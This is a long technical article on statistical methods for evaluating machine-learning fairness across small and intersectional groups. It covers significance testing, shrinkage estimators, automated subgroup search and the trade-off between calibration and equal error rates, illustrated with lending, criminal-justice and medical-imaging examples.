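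The false negative rate depended on about 160 positive cases in one group and 40 in the other, which gives the real gap a standard error of 5.3 percentage points. Shuffling leaves about 100 positive cases in each group, which lowers the standard error to 4.2 points. An ordinary gap in the real data can therefore look unusual compared with the shuffled gaps. Studentizing the test corrects this by dividing every gap, real or shuffled, by an estimate of its own standard error. This reduced the false alarm rate to 4.9%.

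Many evaluators flag any gap above a fixed size without running a statistical test. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, object that this treats a group of 10 like a group of 10,000. They split the COMPAS data into training and test sets in 20 random ways and trained a model each time. For one small intersectional group, a rule that flags gaps above ten points found a violation in roughly half of the splits, which shows how repeated audits can disagree. Their own test found no significant gap in any split. In a large group from the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records, the rule missed a smaller gap that was statistically clear.

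Ferrara and colleagues also calculate how large a group must be for bias to be detectable at all. If a system refuses 30% of people overall, it must refuse at least six members of a group of 10 to provide significant evidence of a disadvantage. If it refuses 90% overall, even refusing every member of a group is significant only when the group has at least 35 members. A rough calculation shows why. At a 90% refusal rate, the chance of 35 refusals in a row is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%. The chance of 20 in a row is 12%, so refusing every member of a group of 20 would not be significant.

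Large datasets have the opposite problem, because even trivial gaps become significant. With 8,000 and 2,000 applicants, the lender's selection rates would need to differ by only about 2.2 points to be significantly different. Petersen and colleagues (2023) argue in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that an expert in the field should judge whether a gap matters, and should see each group's interval instead of a verdict. Intervals are usually more useful than p-values alone because they show how large the gap might be as well as whether it could be zero.

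### Many groups, many false alarms

An evaluator who tests 100 groups with no true differences should expect about five false alarms at the 5% level. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.4%. Choosing which groups to test after seeing the results also makes false alarms more likely, because the evaluator has already picked out the largest gaps. Software that automatically searches for failing groups makes far more comparisons.

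The Holm–Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false alarm to 5%. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 100 tests, the smallest must be below 0.05 ÷ 100, the next below 0.05 ÷ 99, and so on until one fails. That result and all the remaining ones count as not significant. The Benjamini–Hochberg method from the hiring study is more lenient because it tolerates a small share of false alarms.

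Both corrections make real problems harder to detect. If the expected accuracy is 77%, a group of 50 would have to differ from it by about 12 points to be significant in a single test. To be the first of 100 groups found significant under Holm–Bonferroni, it would have to differ by about 21 points.

Single-number summaries, such as Fairlearn's gap between the best and worst groups, also exaggerate differences when there are many small groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined this gap and five other summaries and found that all of them overstate the true disparity. Suppose a model is exactly 80% accurate for each of 100 groups, and the test set contains 50 people from each. Chance alone will separate the best and worst measured results by about 28 points on average. The researchers suggest using the variance between groups and subtracting the part due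 to sampling error:

corrected variance = observed variance between groups − average squared standard error of the groups' results

They applied the idea to a model trained on the Adult data, where the smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test set. With the uncorrected variance, true positive rates appeared to differ clearly by race and by age. After a second correction, for the extra noise that bootstrapping adds, the intervals for both differences included zero.

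### Metrics that change with the group

Groups differ in base rate as well as size, and this affects accuracy:

accuracy = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false positive rate)

Suppose the lender's model had group A's true positive rate of 90% and false positive rate of 30% in both groups. It would be 86% accurate for group A but 82% accurate for group B, because a larger share of group B belongs to the class the model misclassifies more often. Four of the nine points in the real accuracy gap therefore come from the difference in base rates, and the other five from the difference in error rates.

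Precision, which here is the share of approved applicants who repay, can vary even more. With a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%, precision is 94% at a base rate of 80%, 86% at a base rate of 60% and 31% at a base rate of 10%. The F1 score and the area under the precision–recall curve have the same weakness, because they combine precision with the true positive rate. One alternative is precision gain:

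precision gain = (precision − base rate) ÷ ((1 − base rate) × precision)

It equals 0.75 in all three cases. Ordinary precision still matters to a lender, and Northpointe's defence of COMPAS relied on it. But a gap in precision does not show that the model is worse in one group at telling good borrowers from bad ones. AUROC is a better measure of that, because it is largely independent of the base rate and does not systematically rise or fall with sample size.

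Calibration is harder to compare. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts cases into bins by predicted probability and averages the mismatch:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin ÷ all cases) × | observed frequency − average prediction |

In small bins, predicted and observed rates differ by chance, and ECE uses the absolute size of each difference, so positive and negative ones don't cancel out. For a perfectly calibrated model with evenly spread scores and ten equal bins, ECE would average about 14 percentage points in a group of 50 and about 2 in a group of 2,000, although the true error is zero. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) found that this distortion is largest for perfectly calibrated models and can still reach two percentage points with 5,000 cases.

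Researchers nevertheless compare ECE between groups. Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, calculated it separately for the male and female pronouns that six language models predicted. On one set of sentences, Falcon3-7B's ECE was 0.081 for male pronouns and 0.217 for female ones. Part of such a gap could arise because a model predicts one gender less often. Petersen and colleagues recommend a corrected measure that subtracts the expected effect of noise and puts at least ten cases in each bin.

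### The meval toolbox and its two case studies

*meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a software toolbox designed mainly for medical imaging, implements many of these precautions. It uses predictions, true labels and patient details to calculate Wilson intervals for proportions, run studentized permutation tests and apply the Holm–Bonferroni correction. Users can also set a minimum group size.

To limit the number of tests, meval compares each group with people who differ from it on every attribute that defines it. Comparing every pair among 41 groups would take 820 tests, but this method takes 41. However, it compares an intersectional group such as women under 25 with people aged 25 or over who are not women, so a significant difference could come from age, sex or both.

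In the first case study, a model classified photographs of skin lesions as malignant or benign. Its accuracy differed significantly between groups, but its AUROC did not. Sutariya and Petersen attribute the accuracy gaps mainly to malignant lesions being more common in some groups than in others. The model was also very poorly calibrated overall, which neither accuracy nor AUROC would have revealed.

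The second model reads chest X-rays. The researchers tested it on 1,757 images, selected to give each of five racial groups about 35 positive examples of every label where enough existed. They focused on the label "no finding", which means the image shows no disease. Specificity for this label is the share of patients with a finding whom the model does not label "no finding", so low specificity means missed disease. Specificity differed significantly between racial groups, as earlier research had found, but AUROC did not.

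The decision threshold explains this. A ROC curve shows the true and false positive rates a model would have at every threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. White and black patients had similar curves, but the same threshold put them at different points on those curves. The model therefore ranked patients about equally well within each group, but its yes-or-no answers had different error rates. With an average of about 350 images per group, the test could still have missed a modest difference in AUROC.

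The lending model may have the same problem, since its true and false positive rates are both lower for group B. If the two groups' results lie at different points on a single curve, a lower threshold for group B would close the gap without retraining, although the lender would then treat applicants with the same score differently depending on their group. If the curves differ, the lender would probably need better data or a better model.

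### Borrowing strength from larger groups

Intersectional groups become small quickly. In a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients, Herlihy and colleagues counted 2,689 women, 620 women over 80 and only six Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 combinations of race, age and sex, eight had fewer than ten patients. Evaluators often leave such groups out or merge them into an "other" category.

Another option is to combine a group's own result with information from everyone else. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls extreme results towards an average:

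estimate = overall result + w × (group result − overall result)

w = τ² ÷ (τ² + σ²/n)

Here σ²/n is the sampling variance of the group's result, and τ² is the variance of the true results across groups. The weight w is close to 1 for large groups and close to 0 for tiny ones. Suppose the lender's model is 84.2% accurate overall and 70% accurate for one group in the test data, and the standard deviation of true accuracy across groups is five points.

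| People in the group | Weight on the group's own result | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.97 | 70.4% |
| 50 | 0.48 | 77.3% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 82.0% |

Structured regression, which Herlihy and colleagues propose, uses more information than the overall average. It fits a model that predicts each group's result from its race, age and sex, along with details such as previous hospital visits. The estimate for Hispanic women over 80 therefore draws on results for other women, other Hispanic patients and other people over 80. The model also has a separate term for each combination of race, age and sex, so it can represent a group whose result differs from what those traits predict separately. A penalty keeps these terms small unless the data support them.

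On the diabetes records, the method was much more accurate than separate calculations, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Simpler forms of shrinkage gave similarly accurate estimates but had no standard way to produce intervals. Even with the method, the researchers could not detect differences in false negative rates. They concluded that the sample was too small to decide and did not treat the result as evidence of equal performance.

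*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to several organisations that use the same model. Each can share its group averages and counts without sharing individual records. SureMap assumes that a group's result combines an overall level, an effect for each attribute and effects for combinations of attributes. It estimates its own error from the data and chooses the amount of shrinkage with the lowest estimated error.

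The researchers tested SureMap on a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. They trained the model on data from California and evaluated it in the 49 other states and Puerto Rico. With a tenth of the available data, SureMap's typical error was half that of separate calculations, and its estimates were better in 48 of the 50 places. On a set of speech recognition tasks, it reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

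These gains are averages, and the estimate for a group that really is unusual can become less accurate. If the model's true accuracy for the group of 50 in the table is 70%, the shrunken estimate of 77.3% understates the problem by about half. Khodak and colleagues warn that their method biases results towards less disparity and could make a model look fairer than it is, so they consider it essential to examine confidence intervals as well. Reporting the unadjusted result beside the estimate would also show readers the size of the adjustment.

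### When the data cannot settle the question

*Subgroup Validity in Machine Learning for Echocardiogram Data* (Feeney, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested two published models that detect aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, from ultrasound scans. The dataset contained 599 labelled scans, including 505 from white patients, 43 from Asian patients, 27 from black patients and 17 from Latino patients. It came with three overlapping splits into training and test data, each with about 120 test scans. The table gives results for one of the models, SAMIL. Balanced accuracy is the average of the model's accuracy on each level of disease.

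| Group | Scans in each test set | Average balanced accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 100 to 106 | 73.6% | 62.7% to 83.8% |
| Black | 4 or 5 | 62.7% | 0% to 100% |
| Asian | 6 or 7 | 59.7% | 33.3% to 100% |
| Latino | 3 to 8 | 88.7% | 33.3% to 100% |
| Women | 46 to 54 | 80.5% | 62.0% to 94.2% |
| Men | 65 to 74 | 69.8% | 50.3% to 83.9% |

The averages suggest that the model works worst for Asian and black patients, but the interval for black patients covers every possible value. Results also varied widely between test sets. The other model, PanEcho, had an AUROC of 1 for Latino patients in two test sets and 0 in the third, which contained only three scans from Latino patients. The eleven-point difference between women and men was not statistically significant. Feeney and colleagues concluded that there was insufficient evidence that the models were suitable for these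 groups, which is different from finding that the models were unbiased.

Shrinkage would produce steadier numbers, but it could not make up for having so few black patients. With four or five scans from black patients, almost all of the estimate for that group would come from other people, most of them white.

Setting a minimum group size doesn't guarantee estimates precise enough to judge fairness. Petersen and colleagues tested a model that predicts reoffending among young people in Catalonia and excluded groups with fewer than 100 people in the test set, but the uncertainty intervals were still too wide for reliable statements about fairness. When they applied the same methods to a model that predicts depression, with at least 2,000 people in each group, they found clear differences, with AUROC ranging from about 0.6 to 0.75.

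Enlarging a random sample is an inefficient way to measure accuracy for a small group. Measuring an accuracy of 77% to within five points takes about 270 people. Black patients make up 4.2% of the echocardiogram dataset, so a random sample would need about 6,500 patients to include 270 of them. Feeney and colleagues suggest recruiting patients from underrepresented groups instead.

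## Searching for failing groups that nobody named in advance

Every check so far starts from groups the evaluator has chosen. A model can pass all of these checks and still perform poorly for groups the evaluator didn't choose. Researchers have therefore developed methods that search combinations of attributes, or clusters of similar images, for the groups where a model does worst.

### Equal by sex and by race, unequal by both

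*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple example. Half of a population is black and half is white, with equal numbers of men and women in each half. A model approves every black man and every white woman and refuses everyone else.

| Selection rate | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Women | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both sexes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

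Splitting the results by sex or by race alone shows no difference. If half the people in each of the four combinations of sex and race would repay, the true and false positive rates also match. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party, and note that it can happen unintentionally.

To compare groups of different sizes, they multiply the gap by the group's share of the population. For false positives, the score is

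unfairness = (truly negative members of the group ÷ all cases) × | group's false positive rate − overall false positive rate |

In the lending example, the 800 people in group B who do not repay are 8% of all applicants. Their false positive rate is 20%, against 26.7% overall, so the score is 0.08 × 0.067, or about 0.005. Weighting the gap by group size stops tiny groups with erratic rates from dominating the search. It also makes a 50-point gap affecting 1% of people count the same as a 5-point gap affecting 10%.

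### Auditing as a learning problem

Kearns and colleagues find the worst group by training a second model, the auditor, to predict the first model's decisions from the sensitive attributes alone. The auditor can do no better than chance if the decisions are unrelated to those attributes. When it can predict who gets approved, the people it picks out form a group with an unusual approval rate. The auditor needs only the attributes, labels and decisions, not the first model's other inputs.

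To audit false positives, the researchers keep only the truly negative cases and subtract the overall false positive rate from each decision (1 or 0). They fit a linear regression that predicts this difference from the sensitive attributes. People with a predicted value above zero form one candidate group. The researchers then run a second search for a group with an unusually low false positive rate, and report whichever group has the higher unfairness score.

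They also proved that auditing is about as hard as a standard learning problem that no known fast algorithm always solves, even when the groups are simple combinations of attributes. In practice, ordinary learning methods often work well on such problems. But the auditor may still miss a worse group, so the unfairness it finds is only a minimum for the worst case.

The regression version would miss the example above. Approval there does not correlate with race alone or sex alone, so a linear regression gives both attributes a weight of zero. Adding an input for the combination of race and sex would fix this, but the evaluator would have to think of that combination in advance.

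*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the problem occurs in real data. The researchers trained models on four datasets to have similar false positive rates across groups defined by one attribute, then audited them for unfairness to groups defined by combinations of attributes. On three of the four datasets, these models were much less fair to the combined groups than models trained against the auditor. In each round of that training, the auditor finds the worst group and the learner adjusts the model to treat it more equally.

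One dataset describes 1,994 US communities and includes 18 sensitive attributes, mostly about race. The model predicts which communities have high rates of violent crime. Without any fairness constraint, the worst group's score was 0.026, equivalent to a 26-point gap in false positive rates for a tenth of the population. Training against the auditor reduced that score to below 0.005, but the model's error rate rose from 12% to 16%. The researchers also checked the auditor against an exhaustive search of 400 groups based on two attributes. After about 1,300 rounds, none of these groups scored above 0.0028, so the auditor had not missed a large gap in this small case. They measured all of this on the training data, so the results don't show how well the improvements carry over to new cases.

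### Searching a table of attributes

Another approach is to list the groups and check them directly. Suppose there are ten attributes with four values each, and a group can either specify a value for an attribute or leave it open. That gives 5¹⁰ − 1, or 9,765,624, possible groups. Allowing a group to specify at most three attributes reduces the number to 8,440, and Sutariya and Petersen include a limit of this kind in meval. A search with this limit can't find a group that only four attributes together would reveal.

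*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) introduced Slice Finder, which searches for failing groups in two ways. It can train a decision tree to separate the cases the model gets wrong from those it gets right, or start with single attributes and work through their combinations. A tree puts each person in only one group, so it can't return both women and people over 60 as failing groups if the two overlap.

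Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, developed a search that is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring groups without checking every one. The score rewards a high error rate and penalises small size:

score = α × (group's error rate ÷ overall error rate − 1) − (1 − α) × (all cases ÷ cases in group − 1)

The user chooses α, the weight on errors. The search then works as follows:

1. Calculate the size and number of errors for every group defined by one attribute. Discard those below a minimum size, by default 1% of the data or 32 cases, whichever is larger.
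2. Combine the remaining groups in pairs to form groups defined by two attributes.
3. Before looking at the data for a new group, work out the best score it could have. It can't contain more people, or more errors, than any of the broader groups it belongs to.
4. Discard the group if it must be too small, if its best possible score is zero or less, or if it can't beat the groups already on the list of worst results. Discard every narrower group within it too.
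5. Calculate the real scores of the groups that are left, update the list, and repeat with one more attribute.

For the lender's 10,000 applicants, the minimum group size is 100. If only 80 applicants are over 75, the search drops that group and skips narrower ones such as women over 75. Suppose another group has 200 people and 10 errors. Any narrower group within it that meets the minimum size has at least 100 people and at most 10 errors, so its error rate is at most 10%. That is below the overall rate of 15.8%, so the search can discard all of these narrower groups at once.

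This pruning makes very large searches practical. On an advertising dataset with 192 million rows and about 76 million distinct attribute values, only 209 values met the minimum size, and a cluster of computers searched combinations of up to six attributes in under 45 minutes. In the example of black men and white women, if half the people in each cell would repay, the model is wrong about half of every cell, so a search for errors would find nothing. The evaluator would have to count approvals instead. With α at 0.95, SliceLine would then find both groups, whose approval rate is twice the overall rate, because it doesn't discard a broad group merely for having an average rate.

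Its results still depend heavily on α. Group B has an error rate of 23% and scores 0.23 when α is 0.95, the value used in most of the experiments. Suppose the model is wrong for 40% of the 200 members of group B who moved house in the past year. With α at 0.95, their score is −0.99 and they don't appear in the results. With α at 0.99, they score 1.03 and rank well above group B as a whole, which scores 0.41. An evaluator concerned about small minorities should therefore try several values of α.

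*Looking for Trouble* (Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, 2021) introduced DivExplorer, which measures how far a group's results diverge from the overall results. It finds groups with frequent pattern mining, a technique for finding combinations of values that often occur together, and calculates how much each attribute value contributes to the divergence. Results are often repetitive, so the software can remove a narrow group if a broader one has almost the same divergence. The example on its PyPI page sets the limit at 0.01, or one percentage point. If group B's error rate were 7.2 points above average and the rate for women in group B were 7.9 points above, the list would keep only group B.

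Table searches also work on images that come with written descriptions or tags. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) applies SliceLine to details such as a person's gender and how much of the person is hidden. *HiBug2* (2025) limits a similar search by setting a minimum number of cases and a maximum number of attributes.

### Clustering images and describing text

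Many images have no descriptive details attached. Neural networks convert each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and images with similar content usually have similar embeddings. Software can therefore cluster the embeddings and calculate the model's error rate in each cluster, and nobody has to specify in advance what the images have in common.

Somebody then has to work out what a failing cluster contains. Domino, a widely used method, describes each cluster in words using a model trained on both images and text. *AttributionScanner* (2024) warns that this can go wrong when the images differ greatly from those the describing model learned from. It proposes a visual tool for examining the clusters without such a model. Another method, SpRAy, clusters maps of which parts of each image influenced the decision. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find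 Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found that SpRAy performed poorly with complex features and when some groups were very small.

For text, an evaluator can instead start by describing a group in words. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, which uses a large language model to label every example by a criterion the user writes. A bank could use it to find all complaints that mention a bereavement, then check how accurately its own model handles them. The dataset doesn't need a column for bereavement, but somebody still has to suspect that bereavement affects the model's accuracy.

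### Hidden groups in chest X-rays

*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) tested clustering on a model that detects cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart. The dataset, CheXpertPlus, has 223,228 chest X-rays and unusually detailed records about the patients and images. The researchers trained the model on 80% of the images and formed the clusters on another 22,263. They then assigned 22,281 unused test images to those clusters and measured the model's performance in each one.

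The clustering combined the cardiomegaly model's predictions with embeddings from CLIP, a general model of images and text with no medical specialisation. It didn't use the true labels, so a hospital could assign new patients to groups before knowing their diagnosis. The researchers fixed the number of groups at 15, and in the test set the groups ranged from 223 to 4,354 images.

Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across 17 groups based on recorded details such as sex, race and type of X-ray. After correction for multiple comparisons, accuracy in 11 of the discovered groups differed significantly from accuracy in the rest of the test set. The table shows five of them, with the overall results and those for black patients for comparison.

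| Group | What its members have in common | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | | 87% | 47% | 6% | 0.86 |
| Black patients | Recorded race | 83% | 60% | 11% | 0.86 |
| A5 | Positive predictions | 61% | 98% | 98% | 0.67 |
| A10 | Positive predictions, pacemakers | 76% | 77% | 24% | 0.87 |
| A9 | Women, medical devices, positive predictions | 77% | 59% | 17% | 0.81 |
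| A0 | Men with a high body mass index | 89% | 10% | 5% | 0.77 |
| A6 | Unknown | 88% | 22% | 4% | 0.82 |

A good accuracy figure can hide a dangerous failure. In group A0, the model is right 89% of the time but misses nine out of ten enlarged hearts. Bissoto and colleagues suggest sending patients in such groups to a specialist instead of relying on the model.

The largest gap, in A5, is less informative than it looks. The clustering used the model's predictions, so A5 consists almost entirely of images the model marked positive, and any group with that makeup will have true and false positive rates close to 100%. A5's accuracy of 61% is also close to the share of all the model's positive predictions that are correct, which is a little under 60% when calculated from the overall figures. It is useful for a hospital to know that positive results are often wrong, but this doesn't identify a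 type of patient for whom the model works badly.

AUROC is a stricter test, and only A5's AUROC differed significantly from that of the rest. A low value there is unsurprising, because cases with similar scores are harder to rank. A10 had the second-lowest accuracy, but its AUROC was slightly above average. The study is therefore evidence that clustering can find cases where the model's yes-or-no answers are unreliable. It is weaker evidence that the model is worse at recognising disease in particular kinds of patient.

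The researchers also ran a test where they knew the right answer. They added a fake hospital tag and bright vertical lines to X-rays, each appearing on 80% of positive images and 20% of negative ones, and trained a new model on the altered images. The clustering separated all four combinations of tag and lines. It also revealed performance gaps that splitting by either mark alone would have missed. The test was easy because the marks were designed to have a strong effect on the model.

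### Chance findings

A search through millions of groups will always find some that look bad. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it misclassified, if an auditor may define groups after seeing the results. They therefore allow only groups that follow a simple rule, such as a combination of recorded attributes. The amount of data needed then depends on the number of attributes, not the number of groups. Going from 10 yes-or-no attributes to 20 raises the number of groups they count from about a thousand to about a million, but only doubles the data required.

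That guarantee applies to the unfairness score, which multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population. If the score is accurate to within 0.005, the gap for a group that makes up 1% of the population could still be wrong by 50 percentage points, so small groups need a separate check.

Sagadeeva and Boehm think false discoveries are unlikely in practice, because users set a large minimum group size, ask for only a few groups and inspect the results. Those precautions help, but inspection is a weak safeguard because people can easily invent a reason for a group to do badly. Slice Finder tests each group for statistical significance and limits the share of false discoveries. But it ignores narrower groups once a broader one qualifies, and Sagadeeva and Boehm object that this could hide the groups with the largest errors.

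A more convincing approach is to search one part of the data and test the results on another. Correcting for all 9,765,624 groups would require a p-value below about 0.000000005. If the search produces a shortlist of ten and the evaluator tests only those on fresh data, the threshold is 0.005. However, splitting the data leaves fewer members of small groups in each part. Bissoto and colleagues did this, but their test images came from the same dataset, so the results don't show whether the model would also do badly on those groups at another hospital.

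### Groups without a clear meaning

A table search automatically gives each group a description, such as "women over 60 in group B", but a cluster may have no obvious description. Bissoto and colleagues found nothing distinctive about A6 in the records. Two other groups had similar descriptions, yet their true positive rates differed by 24 percentage points, so something outside the records must have separated them.

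The researchers reply that an unexplained group can still be useful. A hospital can send the group's members to a specialist, monitor them separately or ask experts to look for a shared feature. This is reasonable for patient safety, but it helps less in a discrimination case, because we need to know who the members are to tell whether the model is treating them unfairly.

The groups also depend on the software that produces the embeddings. When the researchers replaced CLIP with BiomedCLIP, a version trained on medical data, the performance gaps were similar but the groups were different. Four of the 15 new groups were linked to lung disease, while none had been before. One consisted of older patients, and the link with body mass index disappeared. A single run therefore gives one of many possible ways to divide the patients.

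### Harms that the data do not record

A table search can combine only the attributes recorded in the table. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the US, which found that race or ethnicity was reported for fewer than 4% of the devices and socioeconomic factors for fewer than 1%. Clustering can reveal some unrecorded differences, such as whether a patient has a pacemaker, but only if they affect the embeddings or the predictions.

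Clustering can also miss groups that an ordinary split would find. In the X-ray study, black patients had the largest gap of any recorded group, with more false positives and a higher true positive rate than average. Yet the only racial category significantly linked to any of the 15 clusters was Pacific Islander, so an evaluator who looked only at the clusters would have missed the gap for black patients. Bissoto and colleagues therefore recommend using clustering in addition to ordinary checks.

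Neither method can find a model's errors if the labels contain the same errors. If doctors had overlooked enlarged hearts in one group and recorded those patients as healthy, a model that made the same mistake would appear correct.

### Whether people can use the groups

A discovered group is most useful if someone can use it to form a hypothesis about why the model fails and predict which new cases it will get wrong. Yang and colleagues report that SemSlicer helped practitioners identify groups that reflected systematic problems. This supports using it to investigate a suspicion, but finding a plausible problem is easier than predicting errors on new cases.

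The X-ray study allows a rough test of such predictions. The researchers noticed many pacemakers in the A10 images and suspected that the model relied on them. Pacemaker labels were available for 200 test images. The model's balanced accuracy was 70.0% for pacemaker cases and about 70% for the whole test set, so by that measure, a prediction that it would do worse on patients with pacemakers would have been wrong. Retraining the model to do better on A10 raised the figure for pacemaker cases to 73.2%, but the researchers gave no confidence interval, and with so few images the gain could be due to chance.

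The description of A0 may be just as unreliable as a warning. The model found only 10% of enlarged hearts in that group, but it found 48% among all men and 47% among patients with a body mass index above 40, about the same as for everyone. The model could still do especially badly on men with a very high body mass index, since neither figure covers the combination. To find out, an evaluator would have to select new patients who fit the description, whether or not the software assigns them to A0, and measure the model's true positive rate on them.

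## What an accuracy gap does and does not show

Even a gap too large to be due to chance does not prove that the developer did poor work, because the best possible predictor usually performs unequally across groups whose data differ. Equal results don't prove that a model is fair either. If the labels measure the wrong thing, or the data leave out the people who were harmed, a model can pass every comparison between groups and still put one of them at a disadvantage.

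### Why the best predictor is more accurate for some groups

The best possible predictor gives each person a score equal to the true share of positive cases among people with the same inputs. If 90% of applicants with a certain income, address history and postcode index repay, it gives each of them a score of 90%. It can't do better, because nothing in the inputs distinguishes the 90% who repay from the 10% who don't.

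Suppose everyone in one group has a 90% chance of repaying, everyone in another has a 60% chance, and a lender approves anyone above 50%. Its decisions are right for 90% of the first group and 60% of the second. More training data would not narrow the gap, although more informative inputs might.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that a model's accuracy usually differs between groups, even when the dataset is large and representative. In medicine, for example, unequal living conditions lead to real differences in illness between racial groups, which change how accurate a model can be for each group. They conclude that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness.

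### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues describe four simple patterns. Real data can combine them.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs differs between groups, but people with the same inputs have the same chance of a positive outcome. One town might have more smokers than another, while smokers in both towns run the same risk of lung disease.

In outcome shift, by contrast, the groups have the same mix of inputs, but the same inputs lead to different outcomes. For example, two groups of borrowers might have identical incomes, yet one misses more payments because its members have less family money to fall back on, a factor the lender does not record.

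Label shift means the outcome is more common in one group but looks the same wherever it occurs. Flu might be more common among teachers than among office workers, but it causes the same fever and cough in both.

Under presentation shift, the outcome is equally common in each group but looks different from one group to another. In photographs, for example, an inflamed rash is often red on pale skin and brown or purple on dark skin.

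The table shows what the best possible model is certain to achieve in each case. "No" means that even the best model can fail.

| Pattern | Calibrated, group not an input | Calibrated, group an input | Equal error rates, group not an input | Equal error rates, group an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome shift | No | Yes | No | No |
| Label shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
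| Presentation shift | No | Yes | No | No |

Label shift is the only pattern that guarantees equal error rates, and only if the model doesn't use the group. Suppose a model that uses only symptoms flags 80% of people with flu and 10% of people without it, whatever their job. If half the teachers and a tenth of the office workers have flu, then 89% of the flagged teachers have it, compared with 47% of the flagged office workers. Adding occupation as an input would correct the probabilities, but the model would require stronger symptoms before flagging an office worker, so it would miss more office workers who have flu.

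Leaving group membership out of a model's inputs makes little difference if the other inputs reveal it. Pfohl and colleagues show that the best model then behaves almost as if group membership were an input.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

In no row of the table does one model satisfy both criteria. The lending example shows why. If the lender's scores are calibrated, the average score must equal the base rate, which is 80% in group A and 60% in group B. Now suppose that people who repay have the same average score, y, in both groups, and that people who do not repay have the same average score, x. Kleinberg and colleagues use these two conditions as the equivalent of equal error rates for scores. Each group's average is a mixture of x and y:

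Group A: 0.8y + 0.2x = 0.8, so x = 4(1 − y)

Group B: 0.6y + 0.4x = 0.6, so x = 1.5(1 − y)

Both equations hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, meaning the model never makes a mistake. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and there would be no conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judgement as well as software.

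Chouldechova derived a similar constraint for yes-or-no decisions:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × true positive rate

At present, 92% of the lender's approved applicants in group A repay, compared with 85% in group B. If a new model gave group B the same precision and true positive rate as group A, group B's false positive rate would be 11% by the formula, while group A's would stay at 30%. If the lender matched both error rates instead, 18% of approved applicants in group B would default, compared with 8% in group A. Kleinberg and colleagues do not recommend which criterion to give up. Chouldechova thinks balanced error rates are sometimes worth having even if the score is no longer calibrated.

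Different base rates make some imbalance unavoidable, but they don't justify every gap, however large. In the COMPAS data, Chouldechova compared black and white defendants who were charged only with misdemeanours and had similar numbers of previous offences. The gap in false positive rates remained, so differences in criminal record could not fully explain it.

### Controlled evaluation

Pfohl and colleagues propose a general way to make such comparisons. The evaluator chooses a control variable V, which can be the inputs, the label or the model's score. They then reweight the whole population so that its mix of V matches the group's, and compare the group's performance with the reweighted population's. For group a:

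wᵢ = P(G = a | V = vᵢ)

Mₐ = Σ wᵢmᵢ ÷ Σ wᵢ

Tₐ = average of m in group a − Mₐ

Here mᵢ is the result for person i, such as 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a mistake. If Tₐ is close to zero, the group's different mix of V accounts for its different performance.

Suppose the lender's applicants fall into two income bands, and the model is equally accurate for both groups within each band.

| | Group A | Group B | Accuracy in both groups |
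|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 6,400 | 700 | 90% |
| Lower income | 1,600 | 1,300 | 70% |

These figures reproduce the lender's accuracy of 86% for group A and 77% for group B. To evaluate group B, each higher-income applicant gets a weight of 700 ÷ 7,100, or 0.10, and each lower-income applicant gets a weight of 1,300 ÷ 2,900, or 0.45. The weighted accuracy across all applicants is also 77%, so T is zero and income explains the whole gap.

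Controlling for the label gives a different answer. The model is correct for 87.6% of all applicants who repay and 73.3% of those who do not. Weighted to group B's mix of 60% who repay and 40% who do not, its accuracy is 81.9%, so T is −4.9 points. The two results are consistent because this is a case of covariate shift, in which controlling for the inputs explains a gap and controlling for the label generally does not. Under label shift, the label is the right control if the model doesn't use the group. For the other patterns, only controlling for the score works, and only if the model uses the group and is the best possible one.

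With dozens of inputs, an evaluator can't count people in bands, so a second model estimates each person's probability of belonging to the group. Pfohl and colleagues tested this approach on simulated data for each pattern, training models on 50,000 cases and testing them on 20,000. The results generally matched the theory. Controlling for the inputs removed the gap under covariate shift, or when the inputs revealed the group, but not otherwise. Since they designed the data to follow the patterns, the test mainly confirms that the method works when its assumptions hold.

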